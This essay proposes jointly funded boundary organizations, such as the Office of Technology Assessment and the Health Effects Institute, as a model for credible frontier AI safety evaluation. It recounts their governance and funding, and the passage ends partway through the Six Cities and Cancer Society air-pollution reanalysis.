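# Jointly governed boundary organizations as a model for credible AI safety evaluation

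## Why tests of a contested product are distrusted, and what a boundary organization is

A boundary organization works between science and politics and answers to both. The American political scientist David Guston developed the idea in the late 1990s to explain how some institutions supply scientific advice that political opponents will use. A jointly governed institute is a boundary organization that an industry and a government fund together, under rules that keep either from controlling its findings. The best known is the Health Effects Institute, which has studied air pollution for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the car industry since 1980. Companies that build the most capable AI models, and governments that want to know whether those models are dangerous, now face a similar difficulty over testing. The older institutes offer some evidence on whether a joint body could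 test these models credibly.

A company that makes a product usually has the best data on it and the people best able to test it, but it loses money if the test goes badly. A regulator also has a stake in the result, because officials who have proposed a limit, or defended one in court, look better when the evidence supports it. Each side can therefore find a reason, often a fair one, to dismiss the other's results.

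*Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000) describes open antagonism between American carmakers and the EPA over emission standards by the late 1970s. Much of the quarrel was about the science behind the first carbon monoxide studies. In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require the EPA to ban any new vehicle or part that threatened public health, and to require manufacturers to prove that their products did not. This put a heavy burden on the companies and did little for the EPA, which still had no reason to trust research from the firms it regulated.

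### What it means to test a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models (models that can perform a wide variety of tasks) at a given time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed threshold for model size or the computing power used in training, so which models qualify changes as the technology advances. Lawmakers tend to want a numerical threshold. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 applies the term to foundation models (large models that can serve as the base for many uses) trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

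An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. The most common kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In red teaming, testers act as attackers and try to make the model do what its developer has forbidden. An audit checks the developer's claims and practices as well as the model. A good evaluation report states which version of the model the testers had, how much access they got, what they were trying to measure, which tasks and settings they used, and how the model scored. It then gives a judgment, such as whether the model would give a novice real help in making a weapon. Each of these items involves choices, so a tester who wants a particular result can aim for a low score by allowing the model one attempt and no tools, or for an alarming one by allowing a hundred attempts and describing only the best.

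The underlying science does not yet settle such choices. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) say a measurement should give consistent results that hold outside the test, and they find current benchmarks weak on both counts. Developers build these models for open-ended use, which makes it hard to say what a test should measure, and the same input can produce different outputs. By December 2023, fewer than 6 percent of evaluations of generative AI considered how people and the system interact. Testing can also be expensive. Running HELM, a Stanford suite of benchmarks, on 30 models in 2022 required $38,000 in fees for the commercial models, even though two companies waived their charges, and 20,000 hours of computing on specialized chips for the open ones. Weidinger and colleagues, several of whom work at Google DeepMind, Microsoft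 and Anthropic, conclude that the field needs evaluation institutions, as medicine and road safety did.

Outside evaluators also depend on the developer for access, and often have to accept its terms if they want to see more than a little. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly available products, and that when an assessment uses non-public information, the developer can substantially influence its timing, scope and publication. A government evaluator may have better access, but a government can want its national companies to win, or want support for a law it has already announced.

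### Guston's account

Guston built on an older argument about where science ends. *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (Gieryn, 1983) uses "boundary-work" to mean scientists' public efforts to distinguish science from other activities, and treats the line as something people draw for practical ends. For example, the Victorian physicist John Tyndall campaigned for public support of science against two rivals, the church and practical engineers, and praised different features of science depending on which rival he was arguing against. Regulators and companies do something similar. They have reason to fight over whether a question is called "scientific" or "policy" because the label affects whether scientists or politicians get to decide it.

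Earlier scholars had found that some blurring of the line between science and politics leads to better policy. Guston (2001) accepted this in *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* but warned of the politicization of science and the "scientification" of politics, in which people in one field unthinkingly copy the norms of the other. Something had to keep the boundary stable while people worked across it.

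One candidate was the boundary object, which is flexible enough to suit the purposes of different groups but stable enough for all of them to recognize it as the same thing. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, took the term from their study of a zoology museum at Berkeley. Amateur collectors, professional zoologists, university administrators and the museum's founder, Annie Alexander, all cared about the same specimens and the same Californian terrain, but for different reasons. Strict rules for collecting and curating specimens helped keep them recognizable to every group. Guston and colleagues offer a simpler example, the patent, which a scientist can use to establish who was first and a politician can use to measure what public research money has produced. An evaluation report on an AI model could work the same way if a developer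 could rely on it to justify a release and a regulator could rely on it to set conditions.

Boundary objects last only as long as people on both sides go on agreeing to use them. Guston's answer was an organization with a standing interest in keeping that agreement alive, and he set three criteria for it:

- It gives people the opportunity, and sometimes the incentive, to create and use boundary objects and "standardized packages", such as model agreements for research between government scientists and private firms.
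- People from both sides of the boundary take part, along with professionals who often mediate between them.
- It stands at the frontier between politics and science and has a distinct line of accountability to each.

Accountability to two sides is the central idea in the theory of boundary organizations. The reasoning comes from principal-agent theory, which studies what happens when one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent). The principal cannot fully know the agent's quality before hiring it (adverse selection) or see everything the agent does afterwards (moral hazard). The usual remedies are incentives and monitoring.

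Suppose instead that the agent has two principals who distrust each other. An institute needs money from both an industry and a regulator, and its staff slant a result in the industry's favor. The regulator, which is watching for this, withdraws. The institute loses half its income and also its value to the industry, because a company gains little from a favorable finding that the regulator rejects; it could have produced one in its own laboratory. The same holds if the staff favor the regulator. Each principal polices the agent's bias towards the other, so the agent's safest course is to produce work that both can use. Guston and colleagues call this balancing of interests "almost Madisonian", after the architect of the US Constitution's checks and balances.

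The argument rests on conditions that may not hold. Both principals must need the body, each must be able to detect bias, and they must stay opposed. If an administration and an industry come to want the same answer, the body in effect answers to a single interest, and nobody in the arrangement represents the public. The workshop's participants described their five cases, including the Health Effects Institute, as a check on whether the idea was plausible, and did not set out to prove that boundary organizations work.

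### The Office of Technology Assessment

Guston and colleagues illustrate the logic with the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a small agency that advised the US Congress on technical questions. Congress created it in 1972, largely because members were tired of depending on the executive branch for expertise. Its governing board had six senators and six representatives, half from each party, and the chair alternated between the two chambers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Over two decades the office produced about 750 assessments, papers and other documents.

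The Office of Technology Assessment was not neutral at first, even though its board was evenly split. *Science and Congress*, in The New Atlantis, recounts that board members placed their own aides on the staff. In 1977 the director resigned, amid reports that Senator Edward Kennedy had forced him out to install an aide, and a Republican left the board, complaining that Kennedy had made it a "one-man operation". Kennedy denied trying to monopolize the office, and the director denied that anyone had pushed him out. The next director, Russell Peterson, ended the board's control over hiring. Peterson recalled that when a senator threatened to halve his budget over this, he replied that he would rather have half the money with credibility than twice the money without it.

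It also helped that a committee chair who wanted a study needed the agreement of the committee's senior minority member, and that the reports set out options instead of recommending one. In 1991 a joint project of two think tanks, the conservative American Enterprise Institute and the centrist Brookings Institution, described the office as "considered highly credible by members of both parties" (quoted in Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise*, 2019).

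Four years later Congress stopped funding OTA, though it left the founding statute in force. Republicans had won both chambers for the first time in four decades and had promised to cut Congress's own spending. OTA cost roughly $20 million a year, about 1 percent of Congress's budget. Critics said that its reports were slow and that other agencies duplicated them. Many Republicans also resented its doubts about President Reagan's missile defense program, and some thought the office was too liberal. The New Atlantis adds that OTA had dealt mainly with committee chairs, so junior members felt no tie to it and the large class of newcomers hardly knew it existed.

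Guston and colleagues treat OTA's closure mainly as a sacrifice to fiscal discipline, which does not undermine their account of the office's neutrality. Their account explains stability less well. Both parties could use OTA's work, but neither needed it enough to save the office. Its two principals also funded it from the same budget, so a majority could close it without the other side's consent. Both were politicians, so OTA fits the definition less well than a body that also answers to scientists. With separate funders, a single vote could not end the organization, though either funder could still withdraw its share. The 1977 quarrel also suggests that accountability to both sides is not enough, since the statute had required it from the start and the office's reputation recovered only after the director took control of hiring.

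### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

Both parties trusted OTA, but this did not save it, partly because trust in the science is only part of what makes advice influential. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) distinguish three qualities of information. Information is credible when people think it meets scientific standards. It is salient when it is relevant to a decision somebody has to make, at the time they have to make it. It is legitimate when those affected see the process that produced it as unbiased and think it took account of their interests. Information that falls below a threshold on any one of these qualities tends to go unused, however well it does on the others.

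All three are judgments, and they vary by audience. People who cannot check the science themselves judge it by who took part, which organizations were involved, and whether interests seemed to drive the result. Almost everyone who reads an evaluation of a frontier model will have to judge it this way.

Strengthening one quality can weaken another. Plant breeders in conventional programs kept farmers out of their trials because they feared that farmers' involvement would make it impossible to standardize the experiments. The research stayed credible among scientists, but it lost salience because the crops did not suit local conditions or have the taste and storage qualities that farmers wanted. It also lost legitimacy because nobody had consulted the farmers, who saw no reason to regard the process as theirs. The international maize and wheat center that Cash and colleagues studied was trying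 to fix both problems by breeding crops together with farmers, but did not yet have results.

The trade-off can be smaller. In southwest Nebraska, farmers and water managers with a stake in the results chose the questions for a computer model of the shrinking aquifer, such as what a cap on pumping would do, but had no say in the findings. The scientists kept control of the research and sent it to peer review.

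### Capture, and the opposite failure

A supposedly independent body is captured when it is steered towards the interests of those it judges, those who pay it, or one faction of experts or politicians. Capture takes at least three forms, and a safeguard against one may not protect against the others.

The most familiar reason for distrust is capture by those who pay, which seldom requires anyone to falsify a number. A sponsor can choose the question, withhold data or delay a report, and an evaluator who hopes for another contract may favor the sponsor without being asked. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that AI developers influence timing, scope and publication, which gives them nearly all of these means of influence. Because developers control access, they have these means even when they pay no fee.

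A body can also come under the influence of the government of the day. Before the cod stocks off Newfoundland collapsed, the committee that assessed them had close ties to Canada's Department of Fisheries and Oceans, and inshore fishermen, according to Cash and colleagues, thought it was as politicized as the department itself. Public funding doesn't prevent this influence, because the government exerts it through the funding. *Nondemarcated Spaces of Knowledge-Informed Policy Making*, a critique of Guston's concept from international relations, regards the politicization of science as more likely than the reverse, which would make political influence the main risk to watch for in any institute with a government sponsor.

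Capture by a profession or a school of thought is harder to see, because everyone involved may be honest. President Eisenhower warned in 1961 that public policy could become the captive of a "scientific-technological elite". More commonly, this kind of capture occurs on a panel whose members share the same premises. Roger Herdman, OTA's last director, who later worked at the US National Academies, told The New Atlantis that the academies sometimes left people with conflicting views off panels, since a panel usually had to reach consensus. The Canadian cod assessments had a related flaw, because they included the offshore fleet's catches but had no means of counting the falling catches that inshore fishermen reported. An AI evaluation panel made up only of people who expect catastrophe, or only of people who find the idea absurd, would have the same problem even if its funding were balanced.

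Distance can protect a body against all three, but too much of it can make the body's work irrelevant or late. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, a large scientific review from the 1990s, was meant mainly for the governments that had joined the Convention on Biological Diversity, but it addressed questions that held little interest for them, and they largely ignored it. In 1993 reviewers from the National Academy of Sciences found that even the Health Effects Institute's research, though high in quality, lacked relevance and timeliness. OTA typically took 18 to 24 months to produce a report. That was acceptable for much of its work, which concerned slow problems, but AI developers release new models faster than that, and Weidinger and colleagues note that people in the field expect a benchmark to lose much of its use within a few months. An institute that protected its independence by working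 at OTA's pace would publish careful findings about models that developers had already replaced.

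## The Health Effects Institute: one research body for an industry and its regulator

The Health Effects Institute is a nonprofit corporation in Boston that pays outside scientists to study how air pollution affects health, and publishes their findings with its own critique of them. The EPA and the makers of cars, trucks and engines have jointly paid for its core program since 1980. *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (Greenbaum, 2022), written by the institute's president at the time, reports that it had completed nearly 400 studies, literature reviews and reanalyses (in which independent researchers analyze the original data behind a disputed study again) by 2022.

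### Why both sides wanted it

The 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act gave carmakers a practical reason to pay for research that their regulator would believe. Under the new rule, as it stands in the U.S. Code's *Emission standards for new motor vehicles or new motor vehicle engines* (2010), no vehicle built after model year 1978 may use a device or design feature, such as a catalytic converter, to meet emission standards if it creates an unreasonable risk to public health, welfare or safety. In judging the risk, the EPA must consider whether the device increases any pollutant that no standard yet covers. Terry Keating, an EPA official who wrote the case study of the institute for Guston and colleagues, summarized the rule more broadly, as a ban on any vehicle or part that threatened public health.

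Under a companion section of the U.S. Code, the EPA may certify a new model only if the manufacturer "has established to the satisfaction of the Administrator" (the head of the agency) that its devices pass this test. So a company needed health evidence that the EPA would accept before it could sell its cars.

The EPA was also short of reliable evidence. It had based its 1971 carbon monoxide standard on a study suggesting that low exposures affected the central nervous system. Critics later questioned that study, according to *Status of EPA's Air Quality Standards for Carbon Monoxide* (1984), a report by GAO, which investigates for Congress. When the EPA proposed to revise the standard, it relied mainly on seven studies by one cardiologist. Two other federal agencies investigated him for alleged falsification of results, among other things, and GAO reported that this raised doubts about all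 seven studies.

Charles Powers and Michael Walsh did the most to turn the shared problem into an institution. Powers was a vice president of the engine maker Cummins and its chief environmental officer. He was an ethicist who had taught philosophy at Yale, and he later put together another industry-funded institute, on the risks of toxic chemicals (Phillips, *Ex-EPA Official Heads New Institute On Health Risks*). Walsh ran the EPA's vehicle office, the Office of Mobile Sources. They took their idea to senior people on both sides, including the heads of the major car companies. Greenbaum dates the decisive talks between the EPA's administrator and the chief executives to 1978 and 1979, after years of what he calls "dueling, defensive science".

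The founders then recruited well-known people to the board. Archibald Cox, who was the Watergate special prosecutor until President Nixon had him fired, chaired it until 2001. The presidents of Stanford University and Bell Labs also joined. Keating credits these names with giving the institute "instant credibility", before it had published anything. This fits Cash and his colleagues' argument that people who can't check the science judge it by who took part. It also means the institute's early reputation is weak evidence of the quality of its early research.

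Most of this history comes from people with a stake in it. Powers took part in the workshop that produced the case study and co-wrote the report. Keating was the agency's contact for the partnership in 2018, as EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) shows, and Greenbaum ran the institute. They agree on the structure, and there is no obvious reason to doubt them on it. Two outside reviews, from 1986 and 1993, are better evidence of how well the institute worked.

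### A study's path through the institute

Chris Griffiths of Queen Mary University of London is leading a Health Effects Institute study on whether "nonexhaust emissions" from traffic affect the airways of people with asthma. These are mainly particles from brakes, tires and road surfaces, and electric cars produce them too. Evidence of harm could lead to rules for car parts that tailpipe standards don't cover, so the EPA and carmakers both have an interest in the result. The study was under review at the end of 2025, according to the institute's 2025 annual report.

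The sponsors' only formal power over people is approving new board members, which happens before any study begins. The EPA and the core industry sponsors must both approve each new member, so either side can block a candidate who looks like the other's advocate. In August 2020, for example, the board voted in Karen Seto, a Yale geography professor, and Richard Meserve, a lawyer who had chaired the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, only after both sets of sponsors had agreed, according to the Health Effects Institute's *Announcements*. Meserve now chairs the board.

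Once its members are in place, the board manages the staff and appoints the research and review committees without asking the sponsors. The Office of Technology Assessment failed to maintain this independence in the 1970s, when members of its board placed their own aides on the staff.

The sponsors have the most influence when the institute decides what to study. The research committee and staff ask them what they need to know and use the answers in a plan that the institute rewrites every five years. At this stage, a carmaker may ask for research on brake particles or argue that other subjects matter more. The committee also hears from people outside the two sponsoring groups, then draws up the program.

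An early planning exercise shows how close the contact can be. In the mid-1980s the institute commissioned a set of papers on what scientists still needed to learn about car exhaust and health. Watson (1988), in *Project History and Organization*, describes a meeting in Dearborn, Michigan, in autumn 1985, where the authors presented their outlines to the institute's committees, staff and sponsors and took comments from the audience. The outside reviewers of the finished drafts included scientists from General Motors, Ford and the EPA. Members of the research and review committees also served together on the steering committee, so the separation between the two committees applies to individual studies but did not extend to this planning.

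The research committee then publishes a call for proposals. From this point on, the sponsors have no role in choosing, overseeing or reviewing the work. Under the EPA's current grant, the institute expects to issue about one call a year, each leading to four to eight studies, according to HigherGov, a website that compiles federal grant records. When the COVID-19 pandemic began, the institute's call for research on how air pollution affected the disease drew 45 letters of intent. The institute invited ten full proposals and funded five.

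Independent experts review each proposal, then the research committee makes its own assessment and selects studies. The board reviews the whole selection process before giving final approval. The sponsors' preferences could influence the choice of studies only indirectly, through the board's vote, because the board is the only body in this process whose members the sponsors have approved.

The institute then negotiates a contract with the investigators, whereas many research funders make a grant and wait for the results. The contract lets the institute shape the scope of the work, specify what the team must deliver and bring separate teams together. Members of the research committee and staff stay in touch with the investigators throughout, and the institute carries out regular quality audits and has full access to the underlying data. The scientists may publish in journals as they please,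 but they must give the institute a final report covering every analysis they performed, including those that found nothing.

When the draft report is ready, the research committee hands over to the review committee, a separate panel that had no part in choosing or supervising the study. People who have spent years guiding a project may find it hard to say that it failed. The review committee commissions outside reviews, judges the quality of the work and considers what it means for regulation. The institute publishes that critique with the investigators' report, whether the results are positive or negative, and sponsors have no vote on publication. Printing a study's weaknesses beside its findings helps anyone who wants to attack it, but also leaves them fewer flaws to expose.

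The institute does not recommend policy. In February 2025 it published a study of traffic pollution and births by Perry Hystad of Oregon State University and his colleagues. They found that short-term local measures against congestion seemed to have done little to prevent adverse birth outcomes, while national tailpipe rules had probably helped. The second finding is useful to anyone defending those rules, but the institute takes no position on them. Greenbaum says the board's reason is that if the institute took a side, people could read its later results as an attempt to support that side.

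In the year to June 2025, the institute spent $4.82 million on the studies in its core program and $1.54 million on planning, selecting, managing and reviewing them, or about 32 cents per dollar of research. It spent another $2.15 million on publication and communication, and $1.93 million on general administration, which also serves the institute's other programs.

The procedure does much less to stop a sponsor from influencing what the institute studies. If one side wants to keep a question off the list, the other can press for it, and the research committee can take it up anyway. But neither sponsor will press for a question that both would rather avoid. The five-year cycle of plans and funding is a chance to refresh the research, as Greenbaum says, but it also means the institute must satisfy both sponsors by a set date, because either can decline to renew its funding.

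### Good science that came late

GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986), the first outside review of the institute, was favorable. It found that officials at the EPA and in the industry, where 24 manufacturers were then contributing, considered the institute's work credible, objective and of high quality. GAO saw no reason to stop the funding. It also noted that the EPA got two dollars' worth of research for each federal dollar, which follows from the EPA and the industry splitting the funding equally. The finding on credibility matters more, because the two sides had refused to believe each other's science a few years before. But it covers only the funders' views, and they had little finished work to judge, since six years after its founding the institute had 49 projects and had completed four.

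The same review found that the EPA rated at least 44 percent of the research as highly relevant to current regulatory and policy questions. The agency may have found the large remainder less useful, an early sign of trouble. GAO suggested that the agency and the institute talk more openly so that they would agree on more of the projects.

Carbon monoxide was an obvious test for the institute, since doubts about the science had helped lead to its creation. The institute organized a study at several research centers, so the result did not depend on one investigator, as the EPA's earlier evidence had. Watson described this work as still in progress in 1988. A National Academies bibliography gives 1989 as the date of the institute's report on the effects of carbon monoxide in people with coronary artery disease, nine years after the institute opened and five years after GAO described how confidence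 in the older studies had collapsed.

In 1993 the National Academy of Sciences found that the institute's research was of high quality but lacked relevance and timeliness. Its advice, as Guston and colleagues report it, was mostly to draw closer to the people who would use the work. The institute should improve relations with its sponsors and choose leaders and staff who understood its constituency. It should also write a strategic plan, study a wider range of subjects and look for sponsors outside the car industry. Neither outside review included a complaint that the sponsors were too close. The rules that kept them away from the research seem to have worked, but also to have left the institute somewhat out of touch.

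The academy also told the institute to relax its insistence on "balanced" funding. Each side had contributed about $3 million a year, and the total of roughly $6 million had hardly changed by the end of the 1990s, largely because the original agreement had no provision for raising it. US consumer prices about doubled between 1980 and 1999, so the same budget bought perhaps half as much. Equal shares make this kind of stagnation likely, because one sponsor can't pay more unless the other does too.

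After the review, the institute added board members who could connect it to other groups and encouraged its staff to seek other researchers. It began to study sources of pollution other than vehicles, took on new sponsors and opened up its annual meeting. It also began to reanalyze existing studies, which led to its most disputed project, a reanalysis of two studies of fine particles and mortality. The institute did not follow the academy's advice about balance, at least in how it presented itself. Greenbaum (2001), in *The Health Effects of Air Emissions from the Transportation Sector*, told the Senate that the EPA and the industry funded the institute "jointly and equally".

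These reforms address the relevance of the research more than its speed. A reanalysis or literature review can be quicker than a new study because the data already exist, but original research still takes years. The institute sought proposals on COVID-19 as the pandemic emerged. It published reports on the disease in March and October 2025 and had a third under review at the end of the year. That delay is tolerable for a question about long-term exposure to air pollution, which will still matter in ten years. Keating lists the changes after 1993 but doesn't measure whether they made the research more useful to its funders.

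### Who pays now

The Health Effects Institute's *About HEI* page still describes its funding from government and industry as balanced, but the accounts in its 2025 annual report make that description harder to defend without qualification. The institute's financial year ends on June 30.

| Revenue | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for the core air pollution program | $4.30 million | $2.22 million |
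| EPA contracts for energy research | $2.38 million | $5.14 million |
| Industry contributions | $5.27 million | $5.25 million |
| Other nonfederal grants and contracts | $0.87 million | $0.48 million |
| Other revenue | $0.14 million | $0.16 million |
| Total | $12.97 million | $13.25 million |

The EPA's total payments rose from $6.69 million in fiscal 2024 to $7.36 million in fiscal 2025, when they made up 56 percent of the institute's revenue. The EPA's core grant supports the original program on air pollution and health, while its energy contracts pay for a program with its own research and review committees that studies the exposures of people living near oil and gas operations, including fracking. The EPA's contribution to the core program fell by almost half, while the industry's hardly changed. If all the industry money went to the core program, industry's share of the combined EPA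 and industry funding for that program rose from about 55 percent in fiscal 2024 to 70 percent in fiscal 2025.

The true share may be lower. The accounts put all industry contributions in one row, and the institute's supporters include the American Petroleum Institute and ExxonMobil as well as 19 makers of vehicles and engines. Some of the oil industry's money may go to energy research. Even so, the government looks like the senior partner if only total revenue is considered, while industry probably looks like the senior partner in the program for which the institute was founded.

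The annual report gives no reason for the fall in the core grant, but timing is one plausible explanation. The EPA has funded the institute in five-year blocks, and a new grant began on September 1, 2025, two months after the financial year closed, so the previous grant may have been running out during fiscal 2025. The institute held its spending on the core program almost level, at about $8.5 million. Across all its programs, it ran deficits of $2.18 million in fiscal 2024 and $2.49 million in fiscal 2025, and its net assets fell over the two years from $10.56 million to $5.88 million.

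Timing can't explain the size of the new grant. The EPA awarded $25 million for 2015 to 2020, or about $5 million a year. The grant for September 2025 to August 2030 is $15 million, or $3 million a year, and HigherGov lists the full sum as obligated, meaning that the government has formally committed it. *Reported Outlays Under EPA Grant R828112-01* (EPA Office of Inspector General, 2005) records a single grant of $18.75 million made in November 2000, which is larger than the new one even before adjusting for inflation. The EPA is also back to the $3 million a year it paid in the institute's early years, although a dollar in 1980 bought nearly four times as much as it does now.

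Accounts for the year to June 2026 should include ten months of this grant. If the EPA's money arrives evenly and industry keeps giving $5.25 million a year, the agency's share of core program funding will be about 32 percent that year. With a full year of the grant, it would be about 36 percent, still well short of half.

The EPA's finances make a later increase doubtful. *EPA Funding Salvaged in US Congress Spending Bill*, in Inside Climate News, reports that the Trump administration proposed cutting the agency's budget by 55 percent for fiscal 2026, far more than either chamber of Congress would accept. For fiscal 2027 the administration has asked to cut the EPA's research office by another $235 million, to $281 million, according to Hill Heat's *Budget Hearing* (2026). That office was responsible for the partnership in 2018. The new grant comes from the Office of Air and Radiation, which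 writes the rules on vehicle emissions and air quality, so the institute's government money now comes from the officials with the most direct interest in its findings.

On Guston's account, the institute stays honest because losing either sponsor would hurt it. Equal payments are one way to ensure this, but losing the EPA would hurt even if its money were trivial, because carmakers want research that their regulator will accept. The committee rules also work the same way whatever share each sponsor pays. The description of the new grant keeps the competitive selection, the board's final approval and the published commentary, and it does not give the larger payer more say. The National Academy's 1993 advice to relax about balance therefore looks reasonable.

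A harder problem would arise if the two sponsors stopped disagreeing. HigherGov lists the grant under three EPA goals: clean air, land and water; "energy dominance"; and the protection of American auto jobs. These headings may mean little, since agencies tend to attach their current slogans to whatever they fund. But an EPA that saw its task as helping carmakers would have less reason to watch for bias in their favor, even while paying half the bill. The approval rule for the board would not help much, because it keeps a partisan off the board only if one of the sponsors objects. If the EPA lost interest and did not renew the grant in 2030, the core program would have only its industry sponsors left, and the institute would have to find another public funder or give up the joint sponsorship on which the founders built it.

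## The reanalysis of the Six Cities and Cancer Society air pollution studies

In 1997 the EPA set the first national limit on fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometers across and often come from burning fuel. The agency relied partly on two studies whose raw data only the researchers could see. Industry representatives, members of Congress and other scientists wanted an independent check, and the Health Effects Institute agreed to do one. The result could hurt either of the institute's sponsors, because carmakers sell engines that emit fine particles and the EPA had just based a costly rule on the studies.

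### What the two studies found

In *An Association between Air Pollution and Mortality in Six U.S. Cities*, Dockery, Pope and colleagues (1993) followed 8,111 white adults, randomly chosen from the six cities, for 14 to 16 years, during which 1,430 died. The researchers measured air pollution themselves and asked each person about smoking, education, weight and work. Adjusted for these factors, the death rate in Steubenville, Ohio, which had the highest level of fine particles, was 26 percent higher than in Portage, Wisconsin, which had the lowest.

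Six cities are a small sample, so *Particulate Air Pollution as a Predictor of Mortality in a Prospective Study of U.S. Adults* (Pope, Thun and colleagues, 1995) used a larger one, drawn from people the American Cancer Society, a charity, had enrolled in 1982 to study cancer. About 77,000 volunteers had signed up their friends, relatives and neighbors, so the group was very large but whiter and better educated than the country as a whole. The researchers matched 295,223 participants to government measurements of fine particles in 50 metropolitan areas and followed them through 1989. The death rate was 17 percent higher in the most polluted area than in the least polluted. A parallel analysis of 552,138 people in 151 areas found a death rate 15 percent higher in the area with the most sulfate, a component of fine particles, than in the area with the least.

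Both teams used the Cox proportional hazards model, a standard method for comparing death rates. In simplified form, it assumes that

death rate = baseline rate × exp(*b* × pollution + terms for smoking, education and so on).

The number *b* is the same at every pollution level, so the ratio of death rates between two otherwise similar cities is exp(*b* × *d*), where *d* is the difference in their pollution. This ratio, the relative risk, was 1.26 in the Six Cities study for a difference of 18.6 micrograms per cubic meter, and 1.17 in the Cancer Society study for a difference of 24.5. For a difference of 10 micrograms, the death rate would be about 13 percent higher by the first estimate and 7 percent higher by the second. Both studies found higher death rates in more polluted cities, but the estimated effect was about twice as large in the Six Cities study.

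A hidden difference between cities could produce increases this small. Critics suggested that the researchers had not fully allowed for smoking or lack of exercise, and that a few years of air measurements could not represent long-term exposure. A lot of money depended on the answer. The EPA put the cost of partly meeting its new standards at $6.3 billion a year, according to *The EPA's Fine Particulate Matter PM2.5 Standards, Lung Disease and Mortality* (Arnett, 2010), a critique on the website of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Arnett puts the real cost at $70 billion or more.

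### Why the researchers could not just publish the data

The researchers had promised their subjects confidentiality and given further assurances to the National Death Index, the federal register they used to trace deaths. Removing names might not have kept those promises, because a person's age, town, job and date of death can be enough to identify them.

Some people who wanted the data argued that the public was entitled to anything federal money had paid for. Others replied that this ignored the promises made to the subjects and the researchers' rights in their own work. A skeptic also couldn't easily repeat the study. The National Academies note that repeating a large epidemiological study is seldom possible or desirable, and a second Six Cities study would have taken another 14 years. The practical way to check the results soon was to have someone else analyze the original records.

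### Who got to see the records

In January 1997 the EPA wrote to Dockery and Pope, encouraging "reasonable accommodations" that would let other scientists understand the basis of their work. That April a dean at Harvard's school of public health asked the institute to reanalyze the Six Cities data and offered full access. The Cancer Society later made the same request for its own study. The institute had no power to demand the records, so the project depended on these offers. The institute had already reanalyzed some studies of daily deaths and could reuse that approach.

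The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) reports that the institute's board appointed a nine-member expert panel in June 1997 to oversee the reanalysis. The board excluded anyone who had worked on either study, but it did not automatically exclude people with public opinions about the EPA's standard. Two of the nine, Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, had published criticisms of the evidence. A separate advisory board, which commented on the plan and early progress, included people from General Motors, Mobil, the EPA, the United Auto Workers and the American Lung Association.

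Thirteen teams applied to do the analysis. The panel checked the best of them for conflicts of interest, such as having done advocacy research on the standard, worked closely with the original researchers, or written the EPA's review of the science. It chose a mainly Canadian group under Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. Working in another country probably helped, since the team had less at stake in an American regulation.

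In March 1998 everyone involved signed an agreement on the data. The original researchers kept ownership of their records, and nobody could share the records without the researchers' written consent. Krewski's team had to work in a secure computing facility and return or destroy its copies at the end. Dockery, Pope and their colleagues answered questions and could publish comments on the result, but took no part in the new analysis. They wrote afterwards that they had agreed without knowing who the analysts would be or how extensive the work would be.

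### The audit and the replication

A separate team of auditors drew 250 questionnaires and 250 death certificates at random from each study and compared them with the computer files. A sample of that size would almost certainly reveal some errors if 5 percent of the entries were wrong. Most of the health data were accurate, but the auditors found mistakes that journal peer review had missed.

In the Six Cities study, a programming error had ended the follow-up of some people too early and lost about 1 percent of the observation time, mostly in two of the cleaner cities. In the Cancer Society study, programming errors had left out 7,706 women who used to smoke and 5,421 deaths among women. Correcting these errors generally raised the estimated risks slightly, contrary to what someone who suspected the researchers of exaggerating might have expected.

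The pollution records were in worse condition. The original Six Cities air database no longer existed, so the auditors worked partly from a reconstruction. They could not audit the Cancer Society study's air data because the study used summary figures from other sources and the documentation was gone. Krewski's team built a substitute from EPA databases. In the same 50 cities, it gave a relative risk of 1.14, compared with 1.18 from the original pollution figures in the same model.

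The team then repeated the original calculations with the errors corrected. The table compares the most and least polluted cities. The ranges in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals. If a range includes 1, chance alone could plausibly explain the difference.

| Cause of death | Original relative risk | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Six Cities: all causes | 1.26 (1.08–1.47) | 1.28 (1.10–1.48) |
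| Six Cities: heart and lung disease | 1.37 (1.11–1.68) | 1.38 (1.12–1.69) |
| Six Cities: lung cancer | 1.37 (0.81–2.31) | 1.43 (0.85–2.41) |
| Cancer Society: all causes | 1.17 (1.09–1.26) | 1.18 (1.10–1.27) |
| Cancer Society: heart and lung disease | 1.31 (1.17–1.46) | 1.32 (1.19–1.46) |
| Cancer Society: lung cancer | 1.03 (0.80–1.33) | 1.02 (0.80–1.30) |

The reanalysis found that people in Steubenville died at a rate 28 percent higher than similar people in Portage, compared with 26 percent in the original study. Neither study showed a clear link between fine particles and lung cancer. The close match is good evidence that the original researchers reported their data honestly and calculated correctly. It provides little evidence about whether they chose the right model, because the replication used the same one.

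### What changed under other assumptions

The second half of the project tested the model. Krewski's team added almost every personal characteristic that the questionnaires covered, including marital status, alcohol use and more detail on smoking. It also graded each person's job for dirtiness on a scale from 0 to 6, in case people in polluted cities did more dangerous work. These changes had little effect on the results.

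Characteristics of whole cities mattered more. The team considered 30 of them, from hospital beds to the hardness of the water, and had good enough data to test 20. It could do this only with the Cancer Society data, since six cities are too few to separate so many influences. These are some of the results for fine particles and deaths from all causes:

| Model of the Cancer Society data | Relative risk |
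|---|---|
| Expanded set of personal characteristics | 1.18 (1.09–1.26) |
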